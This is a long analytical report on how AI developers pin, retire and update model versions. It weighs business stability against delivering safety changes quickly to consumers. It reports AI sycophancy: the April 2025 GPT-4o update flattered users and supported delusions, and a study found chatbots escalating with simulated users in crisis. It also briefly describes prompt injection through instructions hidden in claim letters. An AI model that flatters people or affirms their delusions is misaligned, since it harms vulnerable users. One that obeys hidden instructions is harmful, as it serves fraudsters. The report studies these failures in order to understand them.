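| OpenAI API | Aliases such as chat-latest | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | About 1 to 2.5 years for most text models | Requests fail |
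| Claude API | None at retirement; customers change the model name | At least 60 days | Usually at least a year for recent models | Requests fail |
| Gemini API | Aliases such as gemini-flash-latest | From the same day to over 3 months in 2026 | 8 weeks to about 18 months | Google often redirects requests to a newer model |
| Google Cloud (May 2026 rules) | Auto-updated aliases | Google sets a date once the next stable version is out | Typically a year or more | Requests usually fail |
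| Azure (OpenAI models) | A setting on each deployment | At least 60 days | At least a year | Upgrade or failure, depending on the setting |
| Amazon Bedrock | None at retirement; customers change the model name | 6 months, or 45 days for some newer models | At least a year for models launched before September 2026 | Requests fail |

### What a pin does not freeze

Developers can change the classifiers and routers around a pinned model. They can also change the computers and software that run it, which sometimes has unintended effects.

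In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September, although the model versions had not changed. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

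Another bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It could put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer to an English question. The remaining bug was in the step that picks the next word. New code exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, and the system sometimes failed to consider the most likely word.

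Pinning Claude Sonnet 4 did not protect a business from these bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, so two customers using the same version at the same moment could also have had different experiences. The bugs took weeks to sort out, partly because they overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. A company that tests only when it changes model versions would have had no reason to test that month.

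Customers find it hard to tell whether something has changed. In the forum post *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a developer described using Google's preview model to categorize and score short audio clips in batches of 33. The settings had been the same since April, but the results had recently become less consistent. With no other way to check, the developer asked whether Google had swapped the model and whether any model name always referred to the same version. The post doesn't show that Google changed anything, and the clips themselves may have caused the inconsistency.

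Usage rules can also change what a pinned model will do for a particular customer. In September 2026 Google Cloud began a preview of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved organisations use certain Claude models for defensive security work with some of the usual restrictions removed. These included Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale. An approved organisation might now get help with a request that the same version would refuse from another customer.

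Google Cloud now accepts end-user codes like OpenAI's, and says they help prevent enforcement action against the customer's whole project. Without such codes, a business might lose access to the model because of one user's suspected abuse, even if it had pinned a version.

Finally, the developer can change the interface through which customers reach the model. Customers used to be able to set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, and many set it to zero to get steadier answers. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Under that version, requests that include the setting now fail, whichever model they name. OpenAI scheduled a feature that stored customers' prompts on its servers to end on 30 November 2026, and told customers to move the prompts into their own code. Either change could break a product whose owner thought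 it was frozen, even though neither altered any model's weights.

### Urgent safety changes to pinned versions

None of the version rules described above sets a monthly release date like Patch Tuesday. New versions come out when they are ready. Azure gives businesses two weeks' notice of a new default, but the date can fall at any point in the month, so they can't plan their testing around it a year ahead.

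The only provision for urgent safety problems in these rules is OpenAI's exception to its notice periods. If a pinned snapshot turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could retire it in less than six months. The exception doesn't define how serious the problem must be or set a minimum notice, so businesses can't know whether they would have weeks or hours to move to another version.

Early retirement is also much cruder than an out-of-band Windows update, because it removes the whole snapshot, even for customers whose products never deal with the dangerous subject. In most cases a developer would probably add or tighten an outer safeguard first.

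Resellers make early retirement more complicated. On Bedrock, AWS follows OpenAI's retirement terms for GPT-6.1 Sol, including the exception for safety and compliance, so if OpenAI withdrew that model early, the withdrawal should apply there too. For most models on Bedrock, though, AWS sets the retirement dates. If a developer found a serious fault in one of those models, it would need AWS's cooperation to withdraw the old version quickly.

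## Why do businesses and governments want versions that do not change?

A business that builds on a model tests its product with one version, and an update can change any answer the product depends on. Without warning, the business may learn what changed only when its customers complain. Pinning the old version gives it time to test the new one and fix the product before switching. Governments have another reason to want fixed versions, which is to keep the developer from changing what the model will do for them.

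### Do updates break working products?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Both versions of each model were given the same questions on eight tasks, including maths, code, sensitive questions and a US medical exam. One task was to identify which of 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about the same as guessing, since half the numbers were prime. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 50% to 76%.

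The prompt told the models to think step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 usually gave only its answer. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. The share of its code that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. It answered 5% of the sensitive questions, such as how to make money while breaking the law, down from 21%. OpenAI would presumably have counted that as a safety improvement, but API customers could get it only in the same snapshot that followed the prompt less often and wrote less runnable code.

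Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but not its ability. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 numbers that weren't prime, the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version almost none. On their account, neither version could do the task. The code results had a similar weakness, because the June version added text around its code that stopped it from running as written, even if the program was correct.

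Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers, and the March version got about 70% of them right, so it was doing more than guessing "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, which are easier, and this may explain the difference. Their objection should not reassure a business much, because they accept that a product can break when a model's behaviour changes, even if a new prompt would restore the old ability.

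More recent models have the same problem. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied three upgrades among GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using 900 questions on graduate-level knowledge, olympiad maths and following instructions. They asked each model every question 50 times, because a model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. The average score rose in six of their nine comparisons, but in those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse, meaning that the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not explain the fall. They chose tests hard enough to show differences between the models, so the rate may be lower for routine business tasks.

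Some of the losses were only in formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A program that expects an exact format could reject answers with these differences.

Regression rates vary widely between tasks and models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. It counted a regression whenever the old model had agreed with a human judge and the new one did not. The regression rate from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 was 22.6%.

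Tursio, a company that lets businesses search their databases in plain English, had far fewer failures, but they still stopped its releases. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model it had built the product on, but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Some answers named database columns that did not exist, and others came in a format Tursio's software could not read.

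Each Tursio search makes 33 model calls on average, so rare errors add up. If one call in 1,000 went wrong and any bad call spoiled the result, about 3% of searches would fail. New prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. The first migration took a couple of months, and Tursio later cut that to a couple of weeks.

### What an insurer would have to retest

Suppose an insurer has an assistant that helps staff process health claims, and it passed all 2,000 of the insurer's test cases on a pinned snapshot. The developer then releases a new snapshot trained to be more careful about medical advice, and it refuses to answer some medical questions.

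The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, although an update did not cause it. The CDC was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

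The insurer would lose 40 to 54 of its 2,000 cases at Tursio's failure rates, and 88 to 166 at the rates Xu and Wu found when average scores rose. Both estimates are rough, because the insurer's questions are different and this update targets medical answers.

The insurer can't retest only the cases most likely to fail, because it has no dependable way to pick them out. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tried several possible warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answers. Some worked for certain tasks, but none worked for all of them. A full retest might go like this:

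1. Run all 2,000 cases on both versions, ten times each. This produces 40,000 answers. One run would be cheaper but would miss many problems. Of the 202 reliable losses that Xu and Wu found, a single answer from each model showed a change from right to wrong in only 87.
2. Mark the answers. At one minute each, this would take a person about 670 hours, so the insurer needs a program to do most of it. Staff mark a sample by hand to learn how often the program is wrong.
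3. Separate refusals from wrong answers and formatting faults, which need different repairs.
4. Decide which refusals are correct. The assistant probably shouldn't advise a patient to stop taking a medicine, but it has to be able to summarise a hospital letter.
5. Rewrite the prompts to prevent the mistaken refusals, then run every case again in case the new wording has broken something else.
6. Try the new version on a small share of real claims before switching completely.

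Checking a new model version takes more work if the assistant uses several prompts in a row, for example to classify a question, find the policy, write an answer and format it. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends checking each prompt separately whenever the model changes. Banks and makers of medical devices may also have to satisfy formal validation rules.

Verint's paper *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company, which sells software for call centres, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has to replace a retiring model about every 12 months, in every product that uses that model.

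Three people at Verint marked 146 answers together, and the company compared several automatic markers with their judgements. On Verint's own questions, the best marker accepted about 90% of correct answers but also about 38% of wrong ones. Verint estimated these error rates and allowed for them when comparing models. It also counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers. It preferred "I don't know" to a confident mistake, but a system that gave that answer too often would be useless to call-centre staff.

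The insurer's tests could also make the safety change look worse than it is. If none of the 2,000 cases involves someone in distress or a dangerous request, the results will show the unwanted refusals but not the harm the change prevents. The insurer would need to add such cases before deciding that the old version was better.

### The developer's control as a security risk

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, argued in a dispute with Anthropic that a developer's influence over its model could itself be a threat. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting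 operations".

Anthropic answered that it could not do this, and in August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed. The department used special versions called Claude Gov. Once they were in place, Anthropic could not change them, shut them down or see what people typed into them. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can interrupt a conversation, but the safeguards in Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see. Anthropic could only supply a complete replacement model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving. The court set the designation aside and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

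The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply to the argument that Claude cannot be changed remotely, which was that the military could not rely on AI "trapped in amber". A military that wants current AI has to keep upgrading, and Anthropic's latest training decisions influence how each new Claude behaves.

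The majority also held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, though it accepted that they were "noble". The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. On the majority's reading, a safety change made in good faith could count as manipulation if it stopped Claude from doing what the department wanted. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only subversive and deceptive acts, which did not include a supplier openly enforcing its restrictions.

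Opinion outside the court is also divided. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the government after its August defeat, arguing that a vital supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. The technology trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), criticised the September decision for widening what can count as a supply-chain risk. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

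On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The designation remains in place, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

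The California findings show that pinning a copy on a customer's own systems can prevent a sudden change during an operation. The appeals court reasoned that the customer still depends on the developer at the next upgrade. Testing can reduce that risk, but it may not reveal a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Pinning also can't settle a disagreement over permitted uses, because the same contract terms can apply to every version.

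An ordinary API customer has much less protection than the department had. Its pinned snapshot runs on servers that the developer or a reseller controls, with classifiers that can change at any time. A customer that mainly fears interference by the developer therefore needs its own isolated copy, not just a pinned snapshot on the public API.

### How long customers put off upgrading

A pin gives a business time to test new versions, but the business can instead ignore them until the old one retires, and many software projects do. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced retired models or services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the developer had announced it.

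Longer notice generally helped, but the results were uneven:

| What the developer retired | Notice | Replacements that came after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 days | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

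Notice alone may not explain the good result for the Assistants API. The API was a service for building assistants, not a model, and customers had to rewrite their code to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead.

Few of the projects seem to have spent the notice period testing. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on these changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test. Experience didn't help much. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of the changes were late both the first time and afterwards, although the later repairs came sooner.

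Public code on GitHub is an imperfect guide to large companies, which may have staff to track model retirements. Some of the projects were probably not in active use, and 45% of the late changes that Kim's coders confirmed as real migrations were planned changes with no mention of a fault. Projects that never replaced their model are mostly missing from the data. Kim also found few cases in which a dated snapshot had caused the failure. The study is stronger evidence that customers delay upgrades than that pinning causes the delay.

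These delays also weaken the claim that staying on the same version keeps a product stable. After a version's retirement, some products hid the failed requests from their users; one app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Kim suggests that developers put retirement warnings in the API's responses, where the running software can detect them, because an email may go to a contractor who has left.

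For safety changes, the delay before shutdown matters more, because the customer gets no corrections to the model's weights until it switches to a newer version. If most customers behave like the projects in Kim's sample, it will be common for them to go a year or more without those corrections on models that stay available that long.

### Better models and cheaper tests

A business that avoids upgrades to prevent regressions also misses improvements. At Verint, all five models on the final shortlist answered more questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 13 percentage points higher on the company's own questions. Verint chose two other models that were available where it needed them, and expected equal or better quality at lower cost. But Amazon's Nova Micro, a small, cheap model that Verint also tested, scored about nine points lower than Claude 3 Haiku on the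 same questions.

In the study of search relevance, testers who moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. A business that stayed on Llama 3 would have given up more correct judgements than it protected. Safety gains can be even larger, as with the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant.

Better average performance does not help a customer whose own task has stopped working. The insurer still has to find and repair its broken cases. But Tursio recovered all its lost tests by rewriting prompts, and Verint found that its old prompt worked surprisingly well on other models. Many regressions therefore justify delaying an upgrade for a while, but not refusing it.

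AI agents can now do much of the repair work. An agent can run the insurer's 2,000 cases, group the failures, propose new prompts and run the cases again. Kim found that 43% of the code changes in the study listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author. The typical change added only 14 lines across two files. Tests were scarce in the same data, which suggests that AI help with coding has not yet led many projects to check the new model carefully.

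Agents may also be better at this than the published trials suggest. Casey and colleagues found no clear overall benefit from automatic prompt rewriting, but they graded the results with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired in June 2026. Newer models can probably write better prompts and judge answers more accurately. People at the insurer would still have to decide which medical questions the assistant should answer and take responsibility for that decision.

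That decision might take days or weeks. Once Tursio had a good set of tests, it needed a couple of weeks for a whole migration, but AI developers often let customers keep a snapshot for a year or more. The need to retest justifies giving businesses a few weeks before a safety change reaches them, but it can't justify most of a year's delay.

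## Why send safety changes to consumers at once, and what can go wrong?

The main reason to give businesses a few weeks before a safety change is that they need to rerun their test cases, and people who use a chat app at home have none. But home users also have no administrator to hold back a bad update, so it reaches them as fast as a good one. OpenAI released both kinds of update to ChatGPT in 2025.

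### The case for speed

Most people never pick a model version or read release notes. If they had to install safety changes themselves, many would never get them, but the developer can make the changes on its own servers.

Some consumers are children, and some are in crisis. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week. If safety fixes were released monthly, each would wait two weeks on average, and many of those people would be talking to the unfixed model in the meantime.

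A developer can also undo a bad change for everyone. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, and users didn't have to uninstall anything. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags, which are presumably marks on text that may break OpenAI's rules.

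### Routing, parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI's main safety changes for consumers followed several deaths. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco over the suicide of their teenage son, who had confided in ChatGPT. The same month, a man named Soelberg with a history of mental illness killed his mother and himself. The American Bazaar reported allegations that he had used ChatGPT to confirm his belief that there was a conspiracy against him.

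On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan for the next 120 days. ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. By 27 September, ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of conversations.

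The router gave OpenAI time to retrain GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI released the new weights on 3 October and reported that the model now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did. The router then began sending distressed users of other non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster than the reasoning model.

Parental controls were due within a month of OpenAI's September announcement. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Adding Parental Controls and Mental Health Safeguards to ChatGPT*, parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, turn off memory and chat history, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. Rules for age-appropriate answers would be on by default once the accounts were linked.

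Many teenagers have no parent's account linked to theirs, and some give a false age. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) describes a system meant to address this by estimating whether a user is under 18. OpenAI wrote that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. ChatGPT automatically moves users it identifies as under 18 to a more protected version. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager would presumably get that version too.

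Age prediction took longer than the other measures. OpenAI described it in mid-September 2025 and had introduced it in most markets by late January 2026. A faster update channel would have saved little of that time, because most of it passed before the system was ready.

### Did the changes make a difference?

Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT both in the app, where most people use it, and through the API. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, played a user with signs of psychosis or mania, a belief in conspiracies, or a pseudo-scientific theory. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded each reply. The team ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the app and again through the API.

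In the app, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour such as flattery, escalation and support for delusions. GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on and the user got worse.

GPT-4o also behaved much better in the app than through the API. In the app, it referred users to help 40 times as often, and its score for bad behaviour was about half its API score. Kirgis and colleagues used an API alias that OpenAI offers for testing ChatGPT's own model, so the weights should have been the same. If they were, the difference came from something outside the model, such as the system prompt or the router, and app users had protection that businesses using the same model through the API did not.

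But GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app than through the API, so the layers around a model don't always help. The study was also small, its two human graders agreed only moderately, and a simulated user may not behave like a person in crisis. The API tests took place in early October 2025, around the time of the retraining, so the results can't separate the effect of the retraining from that of the router. The study graded only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show how the responses would affect people who read them.

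In mid-August, the API alias for the GPT-5 chat model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good on the same 14 scenarios. By early October, the ratio had reversed. OpenAI's public list of API changes has no entry for an update to that alias between those dates. A business using the alias seems to have received a large safety improvement within two months without being told.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

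The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic shows how a developer can miss a serious fault. In its release note of 25 April, OpenAI promised better choices about what to remember, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. The update was not a safety change, but it reached consumers through the same fast channel as one would.

OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One added a training reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, so this signal can reward agreement. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

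The new model then went through the usual checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Aimed mostly at malicious users; none that could block the launch measured sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares results | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |

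OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers did not name it as the problem, and some worried more about tone and style. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the model because users in the trial had liked it, a decision OpenAI called "the wrong call" in its account of the episode.

There were also signs that OpenAI rushed the update. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), an OpenAI employee said the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line faster. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that two weeks earlier, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Neither report proves that more time would have caught the fault, since running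 the same tests for longer might have produced the same good scores.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the update went out on 24 and 25 April. Users soon reported that the chatbot praised them even when they said they had stopped taking their medication or harmed animals, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

Willison published a comparison of the system prompt before and after OpenAI's Sunday-night repair. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user during the conversation. Changing the prompt could only partly fix the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who pointed out that training had built the flattery into the weights. OpenAI restored the previous weights for free users by Tuesday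 29 April and for paying users after that. Some people had used the flattering model for about five days.

OpenAI then changed its process. It said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and A/B test results were good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

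The episode supports releasing some changes quickly and others cautiously. Returning to the old weights was itself a safety change, and OpenAI was right to send it to everyone quickly. It was unlikely to cause surprises, because hundreds of millions of people had already used those weights. New weights, even those trained for safety, are riskier because they lack that history of use.

### Did the update reach businesses on the API?

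If businesses on dated snapshots did not get the April update, they avoided a fault that affected consumers, which is the kind of protection a split is supposed to offer.

The evidence suggests they avoided it. OpenAI's API changelog lists no new GPT-4o text snapshot for that month, and the latest dated version was still the one from November 2024. OpenAI announced a matching API version in its note on the March 2025 update to GPT-4o, but mentioned none in the April note. Neowin reported on the day of the update that it was available only in ChatGPT.

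Customers on the alias chatgpt-4o-latest may have received the flattering model. The Decoder wrote that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, which conflicts with Neowin's report unless OpenAI updated the alias a little later. Employees who used ChatGPT at work probably got the update too, since OpenAI mentioned no delay for business plans.

A pin is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a snapshot's behaviour can apparently change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The effect it measured was strong in every May run and absent in every June run, and the paper concludes that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. A server fault, like those that affected Claude in 2025, could perhaps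 have caused the same difference. No similar change in a snapshot's behaviour has come to light for April 2025.

If businesses had received new weights a week after consumers, they would never have seen this update, because OpenAI withdrew it within a week. Flattery is easy to notice, which helped OpenAI act quickly. Businesses on dated snapshots also missed the improvements of March 2025. OpenAI had said it would bring these to a dated model "in the coming weeks", but Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that it never released that model.

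### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After users protested, it brought the model back, but only for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said some of these subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

The second removal was final. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be several hundred thousand people. Free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August.

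OpenAI gave organisations and API customers longer:

| How people used GPT-4o | When OpenAI ended access |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free plan | 7 August 2025 |
| ChatGPT, Plus and Pro plans | 13 February 2026, after a short absence in August 2025 |
| ChatGPT, business and university plans | 13 February 2026 in ordinary chats; 3 April 2026 in custom GPTs |
| API alias chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 |
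| API snapshot of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API snapshots of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |

Custom GPTs are assistants that people set up in ChatGPT with their own instructions, and a company may have built several into its daily work. OpenAI gave organisations seven extra weeks to replace them, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users of the API alias had three months' notice, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Free users will have lost GPT-4o 17 months before the last API customers do.

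The retirement moved consumers to a model that OpenAI considered safer, though OpenAI did not present it as a safety measure. The company had described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In a post on X that Wu quotes, an OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon.

Many users saw the same change as a loss. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o, written from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by subject and argument. About 22,900 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, and many gave two:

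| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights, such as choice and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

People who used the hashtag wanted the model back, so the figures don't measure how common these feelings were among ChatGPT users, though they do show that people lost different things. A writer who had worked out a method with GPT-4o needed time to rebuild it, as a business does, and a few more weeks might have helped. Extra time would have been less help to someone who felt they were losing a companion.

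That second loss is hard to separate from the harm OpenAI wanted to reduce. A user who turns to GPT-4o every night may call it support, while a psychiatrist may see dependence, and both could be right. The user's objection to this loss resembles a business's objection that a safety change removes behaviour it paid for.

Between the two removals, OpenAI tried a compromise in which paying users could still select GPT-4o, but the router could send a sensitive message to another model. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. In Wu's sample, 4,540 posts were mainly about interventions such as routing and changes to safety mechanisms, and users often complained in them that the model had become less capable or more rigid. The router protected people without removing the model they liked, but it interrupted the conversations some of them valued most.

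OpenAI has since given paying users more notice before retiring some models. In May 2026 it announced 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. Longer notice doesn't have to delay a safety change, because the developer can add or tighten a safeguard around the old model in the meantime.

### Are consumers the testers for businesses?

In 2015, Softpedia complained that Microsoft's reported plan to test updates on home users first would turn them into testers. Softpedia was writing about Windows, but the same objection can be made to sending AI safety changes to consumers before businesses. Consumers, including children and people in crisis, would encounter the faults first without having volunteered, and businesses would receive a version that consumers had already tested.

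OpenAI already releases some models to consumers before enterprises. In 2025, Enterprise and university workspaces got o3-pro a week after individual subscribers and GPT-4.1 some weeks after them, and they also had to wait for GPT-5. OpenAI gives no reason for the delays in its notes. It may have wanted to give administrators time to prepare more than to test the models on consumers.

How unfair it is to update consumers first depends on what the update does. If a safety change works, consumers benefit first while businesses' customers wait. The router gave distressed ChatGPT users protection that people using an API product did not automatically get. The April 2025 update, however, exposed consumers to a risk without protecting them from anything. The objection to updating consumers first is therefore much stronger for new personalities and features than for safety changes, but the two are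 hard to tell apart when a developer puts both into the same set of weights.

One answer would be to let consumers refuse updates. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a poster asked for a list of changes before each update and a way to defer or decline it. (Another participant suspected the poster was a bot.) A list of changes would be easy to provide. Letting users decline a new personality is reasonable, but the same option would work badly for safety changes, because users whose delusions the old model confirms may be among the first to refuse the new one.

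A staged rollout is a better reply. The developer gives the change to a small random share of every group it can reach, including free users, subscribers, workplace users and businesses on aliases, and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. This way, no single group tests the change for the others. Starting small also limits the damage. If a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000, a release to 500 million people would harm 5,000 of them, but a first stage of 1% would harm only 50.

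A stage with 5 million users would be large enough to reveal even problems that affect few people. About 7,500 of those users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, based on OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. The developer could compare how the new and old models reply to them.

But a staged rollout can catch a problem only if the developer knows what to look for. OpenAI tested the April update on a small group first, and the results favoured the update because people enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI found the o4-mini fault within days because it was already counting content flags. It wasn't measuring sycophancy in April, so it could have made the same decision to go ahead after a smaller first stage.

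Some harms also take longer to appear than a short stage lasts. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Emotional dependence might take weeks to develop. If each stage lasted that long, an urgent fix would reach most people no sooner than it would on Microsoft's monthly cycle, and 99% of users would go without it during the first stage. A developer can shorten the stages for an urgent fix, or protect everyone with a router while it tests the new weights on a few users.

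Random selection shares the risk more evenly, but without anyone's consent. Volunteers in the phase that OpenAI planned after April would consent, but they are likely to be enthusiasts, and few will be in the kind of crisis a safety change is meant for.

Businesses on dated snapshots aren't part of the test, because a developer can't move 1% of their requests to new weights without breaking its promise to keep the snapshot fixed. These businesses can wait for the results from everyone else before deciding whether to switch, but the people who use their products stay on the old model in the meantime.

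## How much risk does an old version carry, and who bears it?

An old version of a model can harm the business that pinned it, the people who use that business's product, and third parties. The business chose the old version and benefits from its stability, but the others had no say. How long a developer should let businesses delay a safety change therefore depends largely on whom the change protects.

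### The business, its users and outsiders

Suppose the insurer's assistant reads letters sent with claims, and its pinned snapshot is easily manipulated by instructions hidden in them. A fraudster could get a false claim approved, and the insurer would lose the money. The insurer can weigh this risk against the cost of retesting a newer snapshot, and it bears most of the loss if it judges badly.

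People who use the product can't weigh the risk because they rarely know which version it runs on. According to OpenAI, experts who judged replies in hard mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Yet two GPT-4o snapshots will stay on the API until January 2027. The business may face complaints or a lawsuit if its product harms someone, but much of the harm will never be traced to the business.

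Outsiders suffer when someone uses a model to defraud them or break into their computers. The businesses that pinned the old version may have done nothing wrong, but if the developer keeps selling it for their sake, a fraudster can open an account and use it too.

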